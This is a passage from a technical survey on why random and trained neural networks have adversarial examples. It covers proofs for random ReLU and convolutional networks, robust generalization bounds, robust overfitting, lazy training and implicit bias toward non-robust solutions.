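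For ReLU units, they noted that a step along $\sum_j a_jw_j$ would also work. This direction doesn't depend on $x$, so an attacker can use it on many inputs. Researchers had already found such "universal" perturbations in practice.

Bubeck and colleagues tested 100 random networks of each size, with 100 random inputs per network. With one hidden layer, a gradient step flipped the output's sign for every input once $d$ and $k$ exceeded 50. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers, although deeper ones needed larger $d$ and $k$.

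### The theorem for several layers

Bubeck and colleagues thanked Bartlett for discussions of the two-layer problem, and two of them joined him to extend the result to deeper networks. The network has $\ell$ hidden layers of widths $d_1,\dots,d_\ell$, input dimension $d_0=d$, and no bias terms. The weights entering layer $i$ are independent Gaussians with variance $1/d_{i-1}$. Let $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest of $d_0,\dots,d_\ell$.

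Bartlett and colleagues proved that if

$$d_{\min}\ \ge\ c_1(\log d_{\max})^{c_2}\log(1/\delta),$$

then for any fixed $x\neq0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, there is a step $u$, forward or backward along the gradient $\nabla f(x)$, for which $f(x+u)$ and $f(x)$ have opposite signs and

$$\|u\|\ \le\ c_3\,\|x\|\,\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/d}\,.$$

The new output is also at least as large as the old one in absolute value. The constants depend only on $\ell$, and $c_3$ grows exponentially with $\ell$. Layer widths may increase or decrease in any order. For large networks, the width condition holds if every width is at most a fixed power of every other, but it rules out a layer exponentially wider than the narrowest one. The variance of the weights doesn't matter, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by the same constant.

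### How the proof works

The proof starts with the output and gradient at $x$ itself, scaled so that $\|x\|=\sqrt d$. Let $D_i(x)$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer $i$ that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Then

$$\nabla f(x)=W_{\ell+1}D_\ell(x)W_\ell\cdots D_1(x)W_1,\qquad f(x)=\langle\nabla f(x),x\rangle .$$

The matrices $D_i(x)$ depend on the weights, which makes this product hard to analyze. But the weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so at a fixed input the gradient has the same distribution as if a fair coin flip decided whether each unit was on. So, with high probability, the gradient has length at least $2^{-(\ell+1)}$ and a uniformly random direction. The output is therefore at most a constant times $2^\ell\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$.

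These two bounds are loose. The gradient's direction is uniformly random, so $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ has the same distribution at every depth and is typically about 1, as it is for the random linear function. Depth can matter only through how the gradient changes as the attacker moves away from $x$.

Moving from $x$ to a nearby point $y$ changes only the matrices $D_i$. Bartlett and colleagues replace them one layer at a time, which splits the change in gradient into one term per layer. With two hidden layers,

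$$\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)=W_3D_2(x)W_2\big(D_1(x)-D_1(y)\big)W_1+W_3\big(D_2(x)-D_2(y)\big)W_2D_1(y)W_1 .$$

Each difference $D_j(x)-D_j(y)$ has nonzero entries only for units that switch. A unit switches only if its input is close to zero at $x$ or changes a lot between $x$ and $y$. Few units have inputs close to zero at a fixed $x$, so each term is small if the signals at every layer change only slightly.

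The bounds must hold for every $y$ in a ball around $x$. The standard method is to cover the ball with a fine grid, prove the bound at each grid point, and add up the probabilities of failure. The number of grid points is exponential in the dimension, so the method can fail when the dimension is large. Suppose the input has 10,000 coordinates, the first hidden layer has 100 units and the second has 5,000. For the second layer, the probability of failure at one grid point is exponentially small in 5,000, which is not small enough to offset a number of grid points exponential in 10,000. But the second layer receives only the outputs of the first layer's 100 units, so a grid in 100 dimensions is enough.

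Bartlett and colleagues therefore place the grid for each layer at the narrowest earlier layer, which they call the bottleneck. They divide the network into segments between bottlenecks and track the ball through each segment. The narrowest layer also limits the size of the ball. The signal that $x$ produces at a layer of width $d_i$ has length of order $\sqrt{d_i}$, and the ball's image must stay much smaller than that. The radius in the proof is $\sqrt{d_{\min}}$ divided by a power of $\ell\log d_{\max}$.

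Within this ball, the change in the gradient tends to zero as the widths grow, while the gradient at $x$ has at least a constant length. For a step $u$,

$$\big|f(x+u)-f(x)-\langle u,\nabla f(x)\rangle\big|\ \le\ \|u\|\sup_{\|v\|\le\|u\|}\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x+v)\| .$$

The left side is the error of the linear approximation. Because this error is small, a step along the gradient somewhat longer than $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ flips the sign of $f$.

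The proof assumes that $d_{\min}$ is at least $(C\ell\log d_{\max})^{240\ell}\log(1/\delta)$ for a constant $C$. Even with $C=1$, one hidden layer and $d_1=d$, this requires a width of about $10^{780}$. The theorem describes the limit of very large networks and gives no figures for practical sizes. The evidence for those comes from experiments by Bubeck and colleagues, in which widths above 50 were enough with one hidden layer.

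### Why very deep networks are different

The theorem can't hold at every depth. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that at a depth of order $d^3$ or more, with suitable widths, a random ReLU network has at least a constant probability of being nearly constant over all inputs of a given length. Such a network gives all these inputs the same answer, so it has no adversarial examples among them but is useless as a classifier.

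A formula in Daniely (2025), *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities on SO(d)*, helps to explain why. If the angle between two inputs has cosine $u$, then after a wide random ReLU layer the cosine is approximately

$$\frac1\pi\Big(u(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2}\Big).$$

Two perpendicular inputs are about 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two, 53 after three and about 5 after 100. Small angles shrink much more slowly. An angle of 0.01 radians loses only about 0.1% per layer, so a few layers hardly weaken a perturbation of 1%.

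In a very deep network with nonzero output, the gradient at a typical point is still as large, relative to the output, as in a shallow network. The function can be nearly constant only if its gradient changes so quickly from point to point that small rises and falls cancel out. The function is therefore no longer nearly linear over the distance the attacker needs.

Bartlett and colleagues left open how sensitivity to perturbations decreases as depth grows from constant to polynomial, what happens in networks of exponential width, and whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Later work has taken up the last question.

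### Wider networks and convolutional networks

Montanari and Wu (2022) answered the question about width in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proving that a gradient step still finds an adversarial example however fast the widths grow. They had found the earlier limits on width puzzling because those limits could suggest that exponentially wide networks are more robust, even though such networks generalize much like narrower ones. Their result also covers infinite width, where the network becomes a Gaussian process (a random function whose values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian).

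Montanari and Wu avoided the grid by studying only the direction in which the attacker moves. This direction depends on the weights, so the weights cannot be treated as independent of it. For a network with one hidden layer and first weight matrix $W$, they first fix the vector $Wx$, which determines the units' inputs at $x$. The part of $W$ that acts on directions perpendicular to $x$ is still Gaussian and independent of $Wx$. Further steps of this kind give the joint distribution of the outputs before and after the attack. The function has to be nearly linear only along the gradient, and the units need not be ReLUs. For the most general units, their theorem shows that the attack's success probability approaches 1 but not how fast.

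Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions in the input, required other methods. Daniely used an isoperimetric inequality, which in high dimensions implies that almost every point of a space lies close to any set that occupies a substantial share of it. The space here is the set of all inputs obtained by rotating $x$. If the network's output is positive on a substantial share of these inputs and negative on another, almost all of them lie close to inputs with positive output and to inputs with negative output. Rotating the input has the same effect on the output's distribution as rotating the random weights, which leaves that distribution unchanged. The fixed input $x$ therefore behaves like a random point in this set and probably has an adversarial example nearby.

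With odd activation functions ($\sigma(-t)=-\sigma(t)$), half of the rotated inputs give an output of at least zero and half give at most zero. Daniely's result then holds at any depth. For example, with probability at least 95%, a fully connected network with $d=10{,}000$ has an adversarial example whose distance from the input is at most 11% of the input's length, unless the output is exactly zero. ReLU networks lack this symmetry, and very deep ones can give outputs of the same sign everywhere, so Daniely assumes constant depth for them.

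For a convolutional network, $d$ in this theorem is the number of channels at each position, not the number of pixels. A color photograph has only three channels, so the bound is useless unless one can treat each patch of pixels as a single position. The proof also gives no method for finding the adversarial example.

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that for networks with smooth activation functions, one gradient step flips the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95. For inputs whose entries are mostly not close to zero, the step has length of order $\|x\|/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the total number of input coordinates, which is essentially the smallest distance possible. They assume constant depth and channel counts that shrink by at least a constant factor from layer to layer. They again prove the result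 by showing that the gradient barely changes near $x$, and they conjecture that it extends to ReLU networks.

### Is near-linearity the cause?

Bartlett gave a lecture at CIRM, a mathematics center in Marseille, in December 2021. In the abstract, he says that adversarial examples occur in random ReLU networks "because the functions that these networks compute are close to linear" (Bartlett (2021), *Adversarial examples in deep networks*).

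Near-linearity better explains why adversarial examples are so easy to find than why they exist, since Daniely's proof that they exist never uses it. Montanari and Wu draw this distinction, noting that isoperimetric arguments show why adversarial examples are common but not why a single gradient step reaches one.

Near-linearity isn't sufficient either, as the linear function with $w$ in the direction of $x$ shows. According to Bartlett and colleagues, Mądry and colleagues saw local near-linearity as a cause of adversarial examples and tried to remove it in training, while Qin and coauthors kept it and trained the network to resist single-step attacks. The published paper's abstract describes the networks as "locally very similar to random linear functions," which is more precise than the lecture's abstract. The randomness makes the gradient nearly perpendicular to $x$ and so keeps the output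 small relative to $\|\nabla f(x)\|\,\|x\|$. Daniely's argument also relies on randomness, which makes $x$ a typical point in the set of its rotations.

In the abstract of his workshop talk *Adversarial Examples in Random Deep Networks*, Bartlett suggested random initialization and label noise (errors in the training labels) as two possible sources of adversarial examples in networks with more parameters than they need. He based the suggestion about label noise on linear regression, where a model can fit noisy labels almost perfectly and still predict well. The model does this by spreading the effect of the noise over many directions in which ordinary inputs vary little, but an attacker can move inputs along those directions.

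## 2020–2026: from simple models to trained deep networks

Yin and colleagues bounded a surrogate for a neural network's loss under attack, but not the true loss. Bartlett and colleagues had no result for trained networks. Later researchers have worked on both problems.

### Other attackers and one hidden layer

In *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri extended the 2019 theorem for linear classifiers from $\ell_\infty$ attackers to attackers in any $\ell_r$ norm. The attacker can now reduce the margin by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_{r^*}$, where $1/r+1/r^*=1$. For weights with $\|w\|_p\le W$, the attack adds at most the same term as in their bound for a single ReLU unit, and their lower bound has the same dependence on $d$. The dimension factor $d^{\,1-1/r-1/p}$ drops out when $1/r+1/p\ge1$. Against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, this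 requires $p=1$, the $\ell_1$ limit that Yin and colleagues suggested. Against an $\ell_2$ attacker, any $p$ up to 2 is enough, and against an $\ell_1$ attacker, any $p$ is.

They also bounded the true loss under attack for networks with one hidden layer of $k$ units. This bound resembles the linear one but has an extra factor of $1+\sqrt{d(k+1)\log 36}$ that no choice of $p$ removes. For 784 pixels and 100 hidden units the factor is about 530, so offsetting it would take about 280,000 times as many training examples. Awasthi and colleagues gave another bound for ReLU networks that replaces this factor with a count of the patterns of "on" and "off" units that the worst perturbations can produce. They considered this a promising way to remove the dependence on dimension, but the bound requires $1<r<\infty$ and so excludes $\ell_\infty$ attackers.

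### The dispute over surrogate losses

Awasthi and colleagues bounded the true loss because they doubted that bounds on a surrogate give meaningful guarantees for the original network. Xiao, Fan and colleagues go further in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), saying that such bounds cannot control the robust generalization gap.

They are right about the gap, but the 2019 surrogate still bounds the error under attack on new data. The surrogate loss is never smaller than the true loss, so the true loss on new data is at most the surrogate loss on new data, which is at most the surrogate loss in training plus a complexity term. Suppose that, under attack, a network has a true loss of 0.05 and a surrogate loss of 0.40 on its training data, and that the complexity term is 0.10. Its expected loss under attack on new data is then at most 0.50, but the gap between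 its true losses on training and new data could exceed the complexity term and be as large as 0.45.

The tree transform of Khim and Loh gives the same kind of guarantee. In 2021, Gao and Wang proposed a third surrogate, the loss after a single step along the sign of the gradient. Since a stronger attack may exist, this surrogate can be smaller than the true loss, so a bound on it doesn't limit the error under the worst attack.

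### Why depth was hard

A standard way to bound the complexity of a class of deep networks is to construct a cover, a finite list of networks such that every network in the class has nearly the same losses on the training data as some network on the list. Shorter lists give lower complexity bounds. Without an attacker, one can build the list layer by layer, treating the earlier layers' outputs as fixed inputs to the next. This method fails when an attacker can perturb the inputs, because the worst input depends on the weights of every layer, including later ones. Two similar networks can also have very different worst inputs.

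Xiao and colleagues found a single input at which to compare two networks. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the networks' losses on the same training example, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be their worst allowed inputs. Suppose $h_1(x_1)=0.9$ and $h_2(x_2)=0.6$. Since $x_2$ is the worst input for the second network, $h_2(x_1)$ is at most 0.6. At $x_1$, the losses therefore differ by at least 0.3, which is the difference between the two worst-case losses. In general,

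$$\Big|\max_{x'}h_1(x')-\max_{x'}h_2(x')\Big|\ \le\ |h_1(\bar x)-h_2(\bar x)|,$$

where $\bar x$ is the worst input for whichever network has the larger worst-case loss. They call $\bar x$ an intermediate adversarial example. The proof never needs to find $\bar x$, only to know that it lies within the attacker's range.

They then covered the weight matrices themselves instead of the layers' outputs. If two networks have nearly equal weights, their outputs are close at every input of limited size, including $\bar x$. For networks with $l$ layers, let $M_j$ limit the Frobenius norm of layer $j$ (the square root of the sum of its squared weights), and let $B$ limit the size of the training inputs. For losses that change no faster than the output, and for $\ell_p$ attackers with $p\le2$, the adversarial Rademacher complexity is at most of order

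$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{l\log l}\,\prod_{j=1}^l M_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $h$ is the largest layer width, counting the input as a layer, so $h$ is at least $d$. The factor $h$ comes from the number of weights in each matrix, because the length of a list that covers all matrices of a given size grows exponentially with the number of entries. For CIFAR-10, $h$ is at least 3072 and $h/\sqrt n$ is at least 13.7. Against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, the bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt d$, which is about 55 here. This factor disappears if the limits apply to the largest $\ell_1$ norm of any row of each matrix, as suggested in 2019, but $h$ remains.

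Their lower bound contains the same product of norms but neither $h$ nor the depth factor, so both may be artifacts of the proof.

### A tighter bound, and where the dimension went

The result had appeared in an earlier form in 2022, and an improvement came out before the journal version. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, proved that the robust generalization gap of a ReLU network is at most of order

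$$\frac{\tilde B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{l}s_i\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{l}\Big(\frac{a_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2},$$

ignoring logarithms and a small term for unrepresentative samples. For layer $i$, $s_i$ limits the spectral norm and $a_i$ limits the sum of the absolute weights. As before, $\gamma$ is the margin, and $\tilde B$ is the largest Euclidean length that a training input can have after the attack.

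The proof uses the same list of weight matrices for every input the attacker might choose, so it doesn't matter that the attacker's choice depends on later layers. A matrix whose absolute entries sum to $a$ is a weighted average of matrices with a single non-zero entry of size $a$. The list consists of averages of $t$ of these single-entry matrices. Drawing the $t$ matrices at random gives an average that reproduces the original matrix's output on inputs of total length $b$ with an error of about $ab/\sqrt t$. A matrix with $m$ rows and $d$ columns has only $2dm$ such single-entry matrices, so the list has at most $(2dm)^t$ members. The logarithm of this bound is $t\log(2dm)$, which grows only logarithmically with the size of the matrix.

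This is consistent with the 2019 lower bound, which grows like $\sqrt d$, because the length of the perturbed inputs can also grow like $\sqrt d$. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation can have a Euclidean length of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so $\tilde B$ can be as large as $B+\varepsilon\sqrt d$.

For CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$, $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is about 1.7, while an image with every pixel value at 0.5 has a length of about 28. If the weights and the margin stayed the same, the attack would raise this bound by about 6%. Xiao and colleagues concluded that "the complexity of standard and robust generalization is nearly identical." Their result matches the first version of the 2017 bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. A later version of that bound replaced $a_i$ with a norm that can be up to $\sqrt d$ times smaller, and the 2024 proof doesn't extend to it.

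### Weights, margins and early stopping

In practice, adversarial training changes the weights and margins a great deal. Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained 88 VGG image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives their results for the 19-layer version on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Evaluation | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No attack | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45% |
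| Standard | Under attack | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial | No attack | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34% |
| Adversarial | Under attack | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90% |

The network with standard training had no robust generalization gap because it failed on every attacked image. Adversarially trained networks had a larger product of weight norms, relative to their margins, than networks with standard training. Xiao and colleagues suggested that networks with small weights can't fit the attacked training images. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, shrank both the weights and the gap but made the training images harder to fit. At a strength of 0.01, training failed completely.

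Larger weights may help explain why the gap without an attack rose from 10% to 26%, but not why the same network's gap is 59% under attack. Xiao and colleagues attribute the larger gap under attack to the factors in their bound that don't depend on training, such as $\varepsilon$ and the width. But by the 2024 bound, longer inputs account for only about 6%, so the rest must come from smaller margins under attack or from something the bounds miss. The bounds for these networks also exceed $10^9$, so at best they indicate which networks will generalize worse.

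Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tested whether limiting weights lowers error under attack. They first found that long adversarial training raises test error under attack. On CIFAR-10, this error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the training loss under attack kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. In standard training, by contrast, test error usually keeps falling.

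Stopping training at the best point made the original method of Mądry and colleagues about as good as TRADES, a newer method with a reported error of 43.4%. Rice and colleagues also tried $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties on the weights and two ways of altering the training images. When they trained to convergence, none of these did better than early stopping, and combining penalties with early stopping usually added little. This is evidence against using the suggested $\ell_1$ penalty to lower test error, although it shrank the gap in the 2019 experiments. The one exception was training with additional unlabeled images, which gave better models at some points in training, though performance fluctuated widely.

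Extra data has since brought larger gains. Early stopping gives an accuracy of about 57% under attack. Xiao and colleagues put the accuracy of methods from 2020 and 2021 at about 60% on test images and 80% on training images. Wang, Pang and coauthors reached 70.69% in 2023 by adding images from a diffusion model to the training data. These tests used attacks of different strengths, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

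### Networks that stay close to their random weights

The proofs for random networks extend most easily to networks that training has barely changed. A very wide network can fit its training data while the weights of each unit stay close to their starting values. Theorists call this lazy training and study it because they can prove that such networks fit their data and generalize.

Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units. Each unit's incoming weights start as independent standard Gaussians and may move a distance of at most $C_0/\sqrt m$, where $C_0$ is a constant. For any fixed input of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, with high probability over the starting weights, every network within this range changes the sign of its output after one gradient step on the input, of length of order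 $1/\sqrt d$.

The proof compares the trained network with its random starting point. The permitted movement of the weights changes the output by at most $C_0$ and switches only about $\sqrt m$ of the $m$ units on or off. The gradient therefore keeps a length of order $\sqrt d$ and changes little near the input, as in a random network.

The result covers every network in the range, so it also applies to adversarial training that stays within that range. Wang and colleagues showed that, with high probability, all these networks have an error of at least 90% under attack, for any distribution of inputs of length 1. In their experiments, robust accuracy rose when they let the weights move further, so the result describes a weakness of lazy training rather than of training in general.

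The theorem requires the width $m$ to be at least $d^{2.4}$ and at most a constant times $\exp(d^{0.24})$. If that constant is 1, no width meets both conditions until $d$ reaches about 3 million. The paper's evidence for realistic sizes is experimental.

### Implicit bias toward fragile solutions

Other researchers studied networks at the end of training, regardless of where training started. A network with more weights than it needs can fit its data in many ways, and the training method determines which solution the network reaches. A training method's tendency to lead to certain solutions is called its implicit bias.

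Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, had described this bias for gradient flow on ReLU networks with logistic or exponential loss. Once the training loss is small enough, the weights $\theta$ grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of a point satisfying the first-order (KKT) conditions of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every training example } i.$$

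Such a point need not be the true minimum. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant doesn't change the sign of the output, so classification depends only on the direction of the weights.

For a linear classifier without a bias term, solving this problem maximizes the Euclidean distance from the training points to the decision boundary, so the solution is the most robust classifier. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that this robustness guarantee fails for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They considered $m$ training inputs of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly perpendicular to one another. A network with one unit per training example can classify all of them correctly and withstand perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. But at every KKT point, a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ flips the network's classification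 of every training example, provided each class makes up at least a fixed share of the data.

This theorem concerns only training examples, which can be nearly perpendicular only if there are fewer of them than dimensions. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation still flipped almost all examples in much larger datasets.

### Clustered data: good generalization without robustness

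Bartlett worked with Vardi and two others to remove both restrictions. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, assumed that the data form $k$ clusters. Each cluster has a center $\mu_j$ of length $\sqrt d$ and a single label $y_j$, and the points in it deviate from the center by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma\le1$ in each coordinate. The clusters must be few and their centers nearly perpendicular:

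$$k\Big(\max_{i\ne j}|\langle\mu_i,\mu_j\rangle|+4\sigma\sqrt d\ln d+1\Big)\ \le\ \frac{d-4\sigma\sqrt d\ln d+1}{10}.$$

With $d=1{,}000{,}000$, perpendicular centers and $\sigma=0.001$, this allows up to 1777 clusters.

They proved that if $d$ is large, $k(\ln d)^2$ training examples are, with high probability, enough for every KKT point to classify new data well. Up to logarithmic factors, this is the fewest possible, since a learner needs at least one example from each cluster. The number of examples may be far larger than $d$, though the proof assumes an upper limit that grows faster than any power of $d$. The result holds for any network width, so extra weights cause no harmful overfitting.

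A robust network also exists. It has one hidden unit per cluster, with weights $4\mu_j/d$ and a bias of $-2$, and the unit's output counts toward the cluster's label. At the center of a cluster, that cluster's unit receives $4-2=2$ and is on, while the other units receive about $-2$ and are off. The network's gradient there has length $4/\sqrt d$, so flipping the sign of its output takes a move of about $\sqrt d/2$. Frei and colleagues proved that for almost all new inputs, it takes a move of more than $\sqrt d/8$.

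Gradient flow finds a different kind of solution. Let $c$ be the smaller of the shares of clusters with positive and negative labels. At every KKT point, under the same conditions as for generalization, there is a vector

$$z=\eta\sum_{j=1}^k y_j\mu_j,\qquad \|z\|\le C\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2k}},$$

with $\eta>0$ and $C$ a constant, such that moving a new input $x$ with label $y$ to $x-yz$ changes the sign of the output with probability close to 1. When $c$ is fixed and the number of clusters grows, this perturbation becomes much smaller than $\sqrt d$. With randomly placed centers, $\sigma=1$ and about $\sqrt d$ clusters, it is of order $d^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors.

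Frei and colleagues explain the result by comparison with the linear classifier whose weights are $\frac1d\sum_jy_j\mu_j$. When the cluster centers are perpendicular, its output at each center is 1 or $-1$ and its gradient has length $\sqrt{k/d}$, so a move of $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips the sign. With a million dimensions and 400 clusters, that distance is 50, compared with about 500 for the robust network. The vector $z$ works because it contains a little of every cluster's direction, and the linear classifier responds to all of them at once. The robust network responds only to the direction of the input's own cluster. Frei and colleagues analyzed the KKT conditions to show that trained ReLU networks, although not linear, also respond to all the directions.

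A short calculation suggests why keeping the weights small favors this solution. In the example with 400 clusters, half of them positive, a network can classify the centers correctly with two hidden units, one whose weights combine the positive centers and one whose weights combine the negative centers. When this network is scaled to output 1 or $-1$ at each center, $\frac12\|\theta\|^2$ can be about 0.03. For the robust network, the lowest value is about 400, mostly because of its 400 negative biases, which are large compared with its other weights. These biases keep the other units off when an attacker moves the input. The calculation is only a guide, since gradient flow need not reach the smallest possible weights.

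The vector $z$ depends only on the clusters, so apart from its sign, it is the same for every input and for every network that gradient flow might reach. This fits the universal perturbations and shared adversarial examples that researchers had found in practice. The same data can be classified robustly when the clusters are tight. Giving each input the label of its nearest training example is then also accurate, and it withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$.

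Frei and colleagues write that results on random weights, which include Bartlett's own 2021 theorem, cannot account for adversarial examples in trained networks, because trained weights are not random. Their proof doesn't depend on the starting weights. For inputs of length $\sqrt d$, a network with random weights typically changes its answer when its input moves a distance of about 1, while their theorem guarantees a change only at a distance of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

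The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer and applies only once gradient flow reaches a training loss below $1/n$. It concerns standard training, so it doesn't show that adversarial training would fail to find the robust network. The limit on the number of clusters means a linear classifier can separate the classes. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for many more clusters, including cases where no linear classifier can separate the classes.
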